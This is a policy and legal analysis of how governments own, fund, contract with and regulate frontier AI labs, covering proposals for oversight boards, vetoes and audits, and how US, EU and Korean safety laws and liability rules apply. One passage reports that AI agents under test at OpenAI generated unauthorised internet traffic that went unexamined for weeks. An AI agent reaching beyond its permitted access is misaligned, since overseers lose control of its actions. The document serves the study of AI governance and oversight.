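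No one has directly tested these assumptions. The argument about bargaining also has a weakness, because a government can negotiate limits on companies it doesn't own. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, member states open private chemical plants to international inspectors. The US government also halted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 without owning the company. A government needs strong legal powers over labs both to stop a domestic race and to bargain abroad, but ownership is only one way to get them.

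The American proposals are vague about how any of this would work. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. In Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, Ball complains that the commission made this its first recommendation but barely explained it, although the plan came close to giving the government command over any resources it wanted for the race. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which its Forethought researchers describe as work in progress, explores a project that several governments would run together. Such a project could end the rivalry between its members, but it would help with the main race only if China joined.

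### A regulator without a stake

One objection is that private labs already escape public control. Schneier and Sanders want to put failed labs under democratic control for this reason, and a lab that can rewrite its own safety framework is not strictly supervised. Opponents of state ties answer that a regulator can fix this without owning the labs. TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026) reports that Ball would supervise labs much as governments supervise banks, by looking at the whole company and not just one product. In an emergency, the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim priority access to computing power without seizing a lab.

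Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, had already proposed handing most of the inspection work to private bodies:

1. A government commission licenses several private organisations that can show technical skill and independence from the industry.
2. A lab may choose one of them, which sets safety and security standards and audits the lab every year.
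3. A certified lab gets protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models, unless the lab was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. The private body can withdraw a lab's protection for breaking the standards. If the body itself is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every lab it certified loses protection.

The last rule is meant to stop labs from choosing the most lenient inspector, since one lab's disaster could expose all the others to lawsuits. Ball assumes that a single government regulator would be slow, short of money and vulnerable to lobbying, including by professions that AI threatens. Ball's example is the office that enforces American chip export controls, which has outdated computers and too little funding. The plan also assumes that private inspectors can stay independent while hiring from the labs, and that labs fear lawsuits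 enough to join voluntarily. A lab with something to hide could stay out and risk being sued.

Ball designed the scheme as an alternative to a central regulator, not as a remedy for state ownership, and it would work badly for a state-owned lab. If sovereign immunity already protected the lab from lawsuits, the offer of legal protection would give it no reason to join. A government with shares in a certified lab would also have a financial reason not to revoke a negligent inspector's licence, because doing so would expose the lab to lawsuits and put the government's investment at risk.

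## The case for separating the roles of owner, customer and regulator

A state that both owns a lab and oversees it has a conflict of interest, and one remedy is to split the two jobs. On this view, a state can safely own, fund or hire a frontier lab if different public bodies own it, buy from it and regulate it, and if its tie to the state doesn't exempt it from any rule. Supporters of this view can disagree about whether public ownership is a good idea. They care more about whether the official who judges a model's safety has anything to lose by calling it unsafe.

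### Separate bodies under the same law

Governments have long owned railways, banks and power companies. The main international standard for running them is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2025), first issued in 2005 and last revised in May 2024. Under it, the office that holds the state's shares should be separate from the offices that make policy for the industry or regulate it, and from any part of the administration that buys from the company or is one of its main suppliers.

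For AI, separating these roles means that a defence ministry shouldn't own the lab whose models it uses, and that neither the ministry nor the lab's owner should run the agency that tests them. Separation might also restore some of a state-owned lab's ability to refuse unsafe military contracts, because its owner wouldn't answer to the defence ministry.

The OECD also wants governments to hold state companies to the same laws as their private competitors, and to enforce those laws equally. Anyone with a legal claim against a state company should be able to sue it, or the state as its owner, without fear of retaliation.

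These rules have gaps for AI safety. The OECD wrote them largely to keep competition fair, so they would give a state lab the same safety duties as its private rivals, however light those are. They also cover only state-controlled companies that do commercial work. Humain would qualify, but OpenAI would not if a state held a 5 percent stake and had no further power over it. The research agency that Schneier and Sanders would create from a failed lab would probably not qualify either, because it would not be a commercial business.

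The OECD guidelines aren't binding, and the OECD acknowledges that countries vary considerably in how far they follow them. The US Commerce Department already combines the kinds of roles the OECD would separate. It holds the government's Intel shares, licenses exports of advanced chips and houses CAISI. If it also held shares in OpenAI, CAISI would be testing the models of a company its own department partly owned.

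### Extra duties for companies close to the state

Under Principle 4 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), states should take additional steps to prevent human rights abuses by companies they own, control or substantially support. For example, they can require due diligence, in which a company looks for ways its work could violate people's rights and acts on what it finds. The case for such steps is stronger the closer a company is to the state and the more it relies on public money. A state-owned lab would therefore face higher expectations than a private lab with a small grant.

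Managers of state companies usually report to officials, who can look more closely at the business than they could at a private one. The state may also be responsible under international law for abuses by a company it controls. Under other principles, governments should keep adequate oversight when they hire companies for services that may affect human rights, such as when a police force buys a model for surveillance.

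The principles create no new obligations in international law, and they don't specify what an AI lab should test. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would threaten the right to life, but a government would have to work out the precautions for itself. A United Nations working group that examined Principle 4 found that states' duties as owners had received too little attention.

The OECD calls for equal treatment of state companies, while the UN calls for additional precautions. A government could do both by applying one safety law to every lab and then using its power as owner or customer to demand more from its own labs. But this requires an owner who pushes for safety, and some supporters of separation want the owner to stay passive.

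In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) would accept public stakes in AI companies on strict conditions. A stake must not bring immunity from antitrust law, a waiver of liability, preference in government purchasing or protection from model-safety rules. A separate public fund would hold the shares, and ministries that regulate, buy or deploy AI could not. The fund's votes would be limited or suspended, and any directors it appointed would have a narrow financial mandate. The government would not promise an automatic rescue. It would also negotiate for a third party to hold the lab's safety documents, so that they remained available if the company failed.

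Kalash's conditions are meant to stop officials from using shares to control what models say or to shield a favourite company. They would also prevent the public's directors from opposing a dangerous release on safety grounds, leaving safety entirely to regulators. Senator Sanders's bill would expressly allow such opposition. A separate fund wouldn't remove the political pressure that comes with a large stake. The OECD takes a middle position, in which the state votes its shares and sets broad expectations but leaves management to the board. It warns that managers of a company with a very passive owner may start to serve their own interests.

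### Checks inside a government project

Separation is harder when a government builds frontier AI itself, because it is then the developer as well as the owner and main customer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government could make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should start one. The proposal has seven features:

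1. **Information escalation.** Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scale up training by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous capability. Urgent warnings go through a channel like CRITIC, the US system for critical intelligence, which cut delivery times to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year. Staff can also dispute a decision anonymously through a representative.
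2. **Pause protocols.** Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run they think is dangerous, but longer pauses need approval from more senior people. The president can also order a halt. Before each major stage, the developers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to go on.
3. **Board oversight.** A civilian board of technical experts reviews the safety cases. An act of Congress gives it the power to block larger training runs and risky uses of a model inside the project, and a supermajority must agree before a model moves to the next stage.
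4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks whether the project follows its safety rules and whether those rules work. Another estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage and has no part in managing the risk.
5. **A geopolitics division.** This office tracks rival countries' progress and plans for crises such as the theft of a model or an attempted coup. It is separate from the developers, who might exaggerate foreign progress to justify going faster.
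6. **A verification project.** Researchers, probably at a national laboratory, develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement to limit AI, such as controls built into chips.
7. **An automated research plan.** The board approves limits on how much authority AI systems have when they do AI research, and on how far they may speed it up, so that people can still review the work.

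Hastings-Woodhouse drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance for the proposal. The paper doesn't give the number of interviews, the experts' names or the questions, so readers can't tell how widely experts support each feature.

The new board would be stronger than one of its models, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. That board oversees US nuclear weapons sites, but the Energy Department can reject its recommendations. However, Hastings-Woodhouse counts the new board as part of the project's leadership, and the auditors would work inside the project, so neither would provide an external audit. A full separation would put the regulator in another agency, as Congress did when it split the Atomic Energy Commission.

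Separating roles may also reduce communication between the people who hold them. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, wanted agencies to distinguish between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it, but for this reason it did not recommend separate staffs. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the staffs anyway and suggests weekly meetings to keep them in touch.

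Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, so a project that followed the rules would probably have to pause. A single national project could at least set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a domestic rival would ignore it.

### Sharing control with allies

A government could also give up some control to other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading Western AI companies. One template is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and those that pay more get better access to technology and contracts. The partners would first train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, they would invest in larger computing clusters, absorb the remaining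 private and national projects, and finally negotiate agreements with adversaries.

Belfield ranks this partnership against private labs and a purely national project on seven criteria. The partnership comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements in a debate that remains unsettled.

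Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions and to inform or consult everyone else, so the allies would not have formal control. Their power would come from being able to object and, if necessary, leave. The threat of leaving would be serious because the project would need chips from Taiwan's TSMC and chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Belfield also suggests oversight by an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

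The threat to leave might weaken as the partnership grew. Belfield suggests that chipmakers could eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership, so a company that left could no longer train frontier models. Allies in East Asia also rely on the United States for protection against China. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war.

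### Who can stop a decision

A lab can have a board, auditors and a regulator without anyone being able to stop a dangerous model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that every lab say publicly who inside it can stop a decision, who answers for approving one, who outside checks it, and what those outsiders can do if they disagree. A proper answer includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a veto that someone has used or tested. A lab that has never used or tested such a veto should admit it.

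In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and OpenAI made the same commitment. This would give outsiders much more information but no veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no frontier lab that had named an outsider with the power to stop any of its work. They propose that each lab have a supervisor whom it does not pay directly and cannot dismiss. The supervisor could block very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. Labs could set this up by contract, but a lab facing an expensive delay might withdraw or move its work abroad, so the arrangement would eventually need a law.

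The supervisor would also need enough time. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised internet traffic from agents they were testing, but they didn't understand how serious it was until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish how long each model took to build and how long independent experts took to check it, and that each lab commit in advance to the checks it must finish before going further.

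The same questions would apply to governments and armed forces. Officials could classify the contents of a decision record but not its existence, so a parliament would at least know there was a record to request. Legislatures could make answers a condition of funding, and government buyers could require them from suppliers.

The paper lists fifty older checks, from football referees to bank supervisors, as illustrations. Its authors acknowledge that these examples aren't evidence that the proposal would work for AI. Three of the four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review. One of the examples shows the limits of formal power. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

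### When one leader directs all three bodies

Separate bodies provide little protection if they all answer to the same person. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both Humain and its owner, the Public Investment Fund. As prime minister, he also heads the government that regulates the company. Moving Humain's shares to a different Saudi agency would not make the company's regulator more independent.

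The problem exists in democracies too. The US president can dismiss the secretaries of defense and commerce at will. If CAISI, in the Commerce Department, found a model too dangerous for the Pentagon to use, the president could overrule it. An independent commission might resist, but its members' protection from dismissal no longer looks secure. The OECD acknowledges that taking action against a state company can cause friction within a government. It also warns that a holding company may be a poor way to separate roles where politicians can interfere with it.

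Supporters of separation answer that at least one check should be outside the leader's control. The OECD would make the ownership office accountable to the legislature and leave state companies open to lawsuits. Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress give the safety board its powers, so a president couldn't lawfully cancel them by order. Belfield would rely partly on allied governments, which no US president can dismiss. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge a supervisor's independence by who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They accept that every supervisor also needs a supervisor, and that there is no final authority everyone can trust.

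Separating the roles works well only where courts, legislatures or foreign partners can defy the head of government. It offers little protection in Saudi Arabia or China, and less in the United States when the president's party also controls Congress. Even then, separation can help with decisions that never reach the president. A defence official trying to protect a favoured supplier would have to persuade another department to ignore a bad test result, and the attempt might leave a record. American states are a further check because the president can't dismiss officials such as California's Attorney General, but a federal contract can override some of the duties they enforce.

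## Whether frontier safety laws reach state-owned and state-contracted labs

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws contain no section on state-owned labs. Whether they apply to a lab with government ties depends on drafting details, such as the meaning of "person", and on how far the US Constitution lets a state regulate the federal government. In Europe and South Korea, whether the law applies depends more on how a model is used than on who owns it.

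### Who counts as a developer

SB 53 applies to a "person" who trains a frontier model, but the text in AGORA's archive doesn't define the word. It clearly covers companies but may not cover government agencies, because California courts often read general words in a statute as excluding public bodies when including them would interfere with sovereign powers. In 2006 the state's Supreme Court ruled that public school districts weren't "persons" under California's False Claims Act, which penalises people who defraud the government, but that the separate organisations running charter schools were. That ruling concerned an unrelated law, but if the same reasoning applies to SB 53, the law would bind a public lab set up as a company and might not bind one set up as a government department.

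New York's definition is narrower. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026, lists companies, corporations, partnerships and similar bodies, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The act therefore doesn't cover government agencies. It is less clear whether it covers a state-owned company such as Humain, because the word "other" suggests that everything on the list has to be nongovernmental. Humain could argue that the act doesn't apply to it, and New York could reply that lawmakers meant to exclude governments, not every business a government owns.

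A state-owned lab may also fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, which New York shares, because it can sell very little while public money funds it. But affiliates' revenue counts too, and an affiliate is any person that controls the lab, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. On this wording, the lab's sister companies count even if their shared controller isn't a "person". Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns most of the telecoms company stc, which takes in roughly $20 billion a year. If Humain trained a model above the computing threshold, stc's sales alone would probably make Humain a large developer under California's law. A minority stake without control wouldn't have this effect.

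A developer below the revenue threshold has far fewer obligations. It must report incidents and publish a short report with each new model, covering basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. It also may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The civil penalties in both laws apply only to large developers, so a small state-owned lab that concealed an incident would break the law without risking those fines. California's Attorney General might still sue under the state's general unfair-competition law, which covers business practices that violate other statutes.

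Geography also limits both laws. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no express geographic limit, but California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. A lab in Riyadh or Hangzhou that offered nothing to Californians would probably have no obligations under SB 53. That would be less clear if the lab published its weights for anyone to download.

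New York's RAISE Act also exempts a state-sponsored project, Empire AI. This consortium of the state, universities and private donors provides researchers with computing power. Its exemption has no conditions, while the one for New York's universities covers only academic research. Empire AI isn't a frontier lab, so the exemption has little effect for now. But if it trained a frontier model, the act wouldn't require it to publish anything or report an accident, as it would require of a private company with an identical model.

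California has no comparable exemption. SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, preferably at the University of California. If a frontier model were trained there, a court would have to decide whether a public university is a "person" under the law.

### Risks from federal work

Both laws focus on "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model contributes to it by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Both laws exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government".

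California's lawmakers added this exclusion late. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, lists it among changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Those changes also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors.

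The exclusion covers lawful activity by the US federal government, so a lab with federal customers still has to assess other risks. OpenAI must assess whether a member of the public could use one of its models to make a biological weapon, but it may leave out the risk that the Pentagon, acting lawfully, will kill people with the same model. The exclusion doesn't cover use by the British army or the Los Angeles police, because neither is part of the federal government. The word "lawful" also creates some uncertainty, because a lab that ignores the risks of a federal surveillance programme is relying on the programme being legal, and a court may not rule on that for years.

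The federal exclusion is less complete for accidents. Labs must report four types of critical safety incident. Two depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, so the exclusion applies to them. The other two cover death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by tampering with or theft of its weights, and don't mention catastrophic risk. If a military system escaped its operators' control and injured one soldier, the lab that built the model would apparently have to tell California within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, though federal secrecy law might prevent it from sending any details.

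The public would learn little from such a report. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and officials must leave anything that would compromise national security out of their yearly summaries. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal reporting scheme in place of its own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. A lab that chose that route could report only to the federal government, whereas in New York it would also have to send the state a copy.

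A lab must publish a transparency report when it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to a third party, including the Pentagon. However, the lab explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial, so it has considerable influence over whether a military version needs a report. It can also remove details to protect national security, but it must then describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

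The exception for federal contracts in California's act applies only to a strict conflict, which probably means that the lab can't obey both the contract and the act. An any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use a model for every lawful purpose, doesn't stop a lab from publishing a safety framework, but a clause that forbids the lab to reveal a model's existence would stop it from publishing a report on that model.

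The most serious conflict could involve the lab's duty to follow its own framework. If a lab had promised never to supply a model without a certain safeguard, then signed a federal contract to deliver one without it, it could not honor both, and California would have to excuse it from the framework. The exception covers only contracts that the developer itself signs with a federal body, so a lab that reaches the military through another company, as Anthropic first did through the software company Palantir, might not be able to use it for that work.

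New York's RAISE Act has no exception for federal contracts, so a lab would have to rely on its right to redact documents or argue that federal law overrides state law. A Pentagon contract could therefore suspend a duty in California while leaving the matching duty in New York in place.

### Audits and owners in New York

New York's original act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was much tougher. It would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the result, and it would have barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Cooley, the amendments that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed both rules and the act's special protection for whistleblowers. California's bill at one stage required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement too.

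The loss matters most for classified work, because neither state now guarantees that anyone outside the lab can check it. The executive branch has partly taken up the idea of external audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Because this deadline comes from the White House rather than a statute, a later administration could abandon it more easily.

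New York added a rule on ownership that California lacks. Once the act takes effect, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The 5 percent stake that OpenAI and the US government have discussed would have to be listed, though it could fall below the threshold if OpenAI later issued more shares.

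For a publicly traded company, the threshold rises to 50 percent, so OpenAI could stop listing the government as an owner if it went public. The rule also covers only ownership, not influence, so a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel would not appear on the form, whatever vetoes it carried. The regulator must publish the names of the developers that file, but the act doesn't expressly require it to publish their owners.

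### Why states can't readily regulate federal bodies

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so courts have long held that states can't control federal operations, a doctrine called intergovernmental immunity. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court ruled that Maryland couldn't punish a postal employee for driving a mail truck without a state licence. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), it ruled that Kentucky couldn't make army bases and other federal sites obtain state pollution permits. The Court required clear agreement from Congress, which had told those sites to follow state air-quality rules but hadn't clearly agreed to the permits.

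Private suppliers have much less protection. A state may regulate a company that works for the federal government if the law doesn't regulate the government directly or treat the government or its suppliers worse than others. *North Dakota v. United States* (1990) is a useful comparison for AI labs. North Dakota required out-of-state companies that sold alcohol to military bases to label the bottles and file monthly reports, and the Supreme Court upheld both rules even though they made supplying the bases more expensive. In 2022 the Court struck down a Washington State workers' compensation law because it singled out people who worked for the federal government at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site.

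California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat all large private developers alike, so the Constitution would probably let both states require the Pentagon's suppliers to publish safety frameworks and report accidents. California may have made a broader exception for federal contracts than it had to. But a state probably couldn't ban a lab from supplying the military with a model. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled against California's ban on private immigration detention centres because it would have let the state control how a federal agency did its job. New York's abandoned ban on deploying dangerous models would have faced the same objection if applied to military sales.

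National laboratories are closer to the government than ordinary suppliers are, because they are federal property and do federal work even when a contractor runs them. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), which concerned a privately run uranium plant in Ohio, the Supreme Court said that such a facility is protected from direct state regulation unless Congress clearly allows it. The worker in that case won because Congress had allowed the kind of state rule he relied on. Congress has not clearly given states power over AI safety at national laboratories. Argonne's contractor may be a "person" under SB 53, but a state that tried to supervise the contractor's model training would probably lose in court.

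If Congress nationalized OpenAI by turning it into a federal agency, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, the lab would therefore no longer have to give California a safety framework or incident reports unless Congress required it to. Two state attorneys general would also lose the power to take the lab to court.

A lab half owned under Senator Sanders's bill would be a closer case. The Supreme Court held in 1966 that the American Red Cross was immune from a state tax because of its close ties to the federal government, even though it isn't a government agency. A half-owned lab could make a similar argument, but it would sell products for profit, which weakens the comparison. A 5 percent stake would be far too small to support the argument.

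A separate federal law, not intergovernmental immunity, protects foreign governments and the companies they own, but it generally doesn't cover their commercial activity in the United States. Selling access to a model is commercial activity, so Humain would have trouble using its state ownership to block a California lawsuit over a product it sold there.

### Military exclusions in Europe and South Korea

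The European Union's AI Act avoids the American argument about persons by defining a "provider" as any company, public authority, agency or other body that develops a model and puts it on the European market, even free of charge. A general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold doesn't depend on revenue, so a state-owned lab with no sales has the same duties as Google. Switzerland's public Apertus model avoids the heaviest duties only because its training used somewhat less computing power than the threshold.

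The act's main exclusion is for AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company does the work. A system with both military and civilian users stays under the act, and a military system that someone later puts to civilian use comes under it. A defence contract therefore doesn't change the duties that a lab like OpenAI has for its public model. A state-owned lab that worked only for its army would be largely exempt.

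It is not entirely clear whether the military exclusion covers general-purpose models, because the text mentions only AI systems, meaning the finished products that contain them. A lab that sold a model only to a European army would argue that the exclusion applies, and would probably be right, because national security remains the responsibility of the EU's member states. Another exclusion covers models that a body develops and uses only for scientific research.

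The rules on fining a public body depend on which duty it breached. The European Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models and can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That provision has no exemption for public authorities. National regulators impose the fines for breaches of most other duties, such as those on high-risk systems, and each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. A government could therefore exempt its police force from fines for misusing an AI system but could not exempt a state-owned lab from the Commission's fines for an untested model. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions.

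South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also covers state bodies that do AI business. Its main safety duties apply to systems that reach 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in California, and meet further tests of how advanced and risky they are. Operators must assess and reduce risks over the whole life of a system, prepare for accidents and report the results to the science ministry. The act excludes AI developed and used only for defence or national security. But the highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry can fine an operator for breaking the safety rules only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a large lab, the penalties are so small that the defence exclusion hardly affects its incentives.

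The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention applies to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, but gives governments more choice about how they deal with the rest of the private sector. A lab that processed benefit claims for a ministry would therefore face firmer international rules than one selling chatbots to the public.

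However, the convention does not cover national defence, and countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. It binds only countries that ratify it, and it leaves them to write the detailed rules. The United States signed it in 2024, but signing alone does not make it binding there.

### The three federal bills

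Congress could close many of the American gaps, because a federal law can bind federal agencies. Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsor | Who tests the models | Main power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
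| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

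The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and CAISI could limit how fast a lab's models become more capable. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The comparison by Hashim and colleagues covers private developers but not government-owned, classified or defence models. Whether the final text applies to those models will depend largely on its definitions. The Supreme Court presumes that "person" in a federal statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. In 2019 it applied this presumption to stop the Postal Service from using a procedure for challenging patents. If Congress regulated every "person" who trains a frontier model without indicating that this includes the government,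 a national laboratory could claim to be exempt. Similarly, a rule about "release" might not cover a model that a lab secretly gives to the Pentagon. Requiring testing before internal use would reduce that problem, provided the evaluators had security clearances.

Sen. Schiff's separate bill, the HALO Act, would limit the Defense Department's use of AI in lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance, according to his office's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). These limits would bind the department as a customer, but they wouldn't set rules for how a lab tests a model before supplying it.

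Hashim and colleagues write that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But permission to pass stricter laws for companies is probably not the clear permission that *Hancock* requires before a state can regulate a federal site. Congress would have to explicitly authorize California to inspect a national laboratory's models. It did this for state air pollution permits a year after *Hancock*, in response to the decision.

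Earlier drafts would have restricted state regulation more. The *Great American AI Act* would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

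The coverage test in that July version suits state-owned labs better than California's revenue test. Rep. Obernolte's office said the version tied coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments". A publicly funded lab can spend billions while selling almost nothing, so a spending test would cover it without any argument about its sister companies' revenue.

### One model, five owners

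Suppose a lab trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is three times the threshold in California and New York and thirty times the European one, so the model itself is covered in all three places. The table shows how the duties change with the owner. It assumes the model is available in each place, except for the national laboratory's model, which the laboratory keeps for its own research. "Settled" means the wording of the law or a court ruling gives a clear answer. "Inference" marks a reading that a court could reject.

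| Owner | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm with $2 billion revenue | Settled: safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Settled: similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours, a disclosure statement and a fee | Settled: testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
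| The same firm with a classified US contract | Settled: the same duties, except for risks from lawful federal activity; the firm may redact documents. Inference: the contract can override a promise in the framework | Settled: the same exclusion and right to redact, but no exception for contracts. Inference: federal secrecy law limits what the firm can report | Settled: no change for the public model. Inference: a version only for military use is exempt |
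| The same firm with a 5 percent US government stake | Settled: no change | Settled: the firm must list the government as an owner if it is privately held, but not if it is publicly traded | Settled: no change |
| Foreign state-owned lab with $50 million revenue | Inference: the full duties if sister companies bring revenue above $500 million; otherwise short transparency reports and incident reports, without the act's fines | Inference: possibly no duties, because of the word "nongovernmental"; otherwise as in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours | Settled: the same duties as the private firm |
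| US national laboratory | Inference: no enforceable duties, because of federal immunity | Inference: no enforceable duties, for the same reason | Settled: no duties while the model serves only the laboratory's own research and stays off the European market |

The classified contract changes the private firm's duties more than the government's 5 percent stake, which affects only one line on a New York form. The contract removes a group of risks from the firm's assessments and may let it depart from its own framework, even if the government owns no part of the company.

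If the national laboratory released its model's weights in Europe, the Department of Energy or its contractor could become a provider under the AI Act, since the definition covers public agencies and models offered free of charge. But a release outside any business activity might not count as putting the model on the market, and the United States would probably claim immunity from a European fine.

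The possible fines also differ widely. The private firm risks up to $1 million per violation in California, which is 0.05 percent of its yearly revenue, and up to $3 million for each repeat violation in New York. The European Commission could fine it up to about $60 million, or 3 percent of its revenue. For the foreign state-owned lab, 3 percent would be only $1.5 million, so the €15 million limit applies instead, and a maximum fine would take about a third of its yearly revenue. California could not fine this lab under SB 53 unless its sister companies' revenue counted.

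## Who is liable when a state-tied lab causes harm

Fines under the frontier safety laws go to governments, so anyone who wants compensation for harm from a model has to sue. People harmed by a private lab's model can sue for negligence, or for product liability if the model was defective, though American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Ball describes liability law as the country's default way of governing frontier AI, but most of it is state law and varies by state. A lab's ties to a government can remove the right to sue or give the lab new defences.

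### When the lab is part of the US government

Sovereign immunity once protected the US government from nearly all negligence claims. Until 1946, people injured by federal employees could in practice get compensation only by asking Congress to pass a special act granting it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*. That year Congress passed the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence much as they could sue a private person under local law. The employees are not personally liable for negligence at work. A judge tries the case without a jury. Victims have to prove negligence, so they would lose if a federal lab's model caused a disaster even though the lab had taken every reasonable precaution.

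The act's most important exception covers discretionary functions, which are decisions that the law leaves to officials' judgement. The government is immune if the employee had a choice and it was the kind of choice that can involve public policy, such as weighing safety against cost. This holds even if the employee abused that discretion. The government would almost certainly be immune if a federal lab released a model early to stay ahead of China. It would have a weaker claim to immunity if an engineer forgot to turn on a monitoring system, because forgetting is not a policy decision.

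Congress can narrow the discretionary function exception by writing rules that leave officials no choice. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a child who caught polio from a vaccine sued the government for licensing the manufacturer without getting the test data that the law required. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because officials had no discretion to issue a license without the data. A statute that barred a federal lab from deploying a model before it passed a particular test would have the same effect, but one that only required the lab to "consider" catastrophic risks would not. Only federal rules count, so victims could not get around the exception by showing that a federal lab had ignored California's SB 53.

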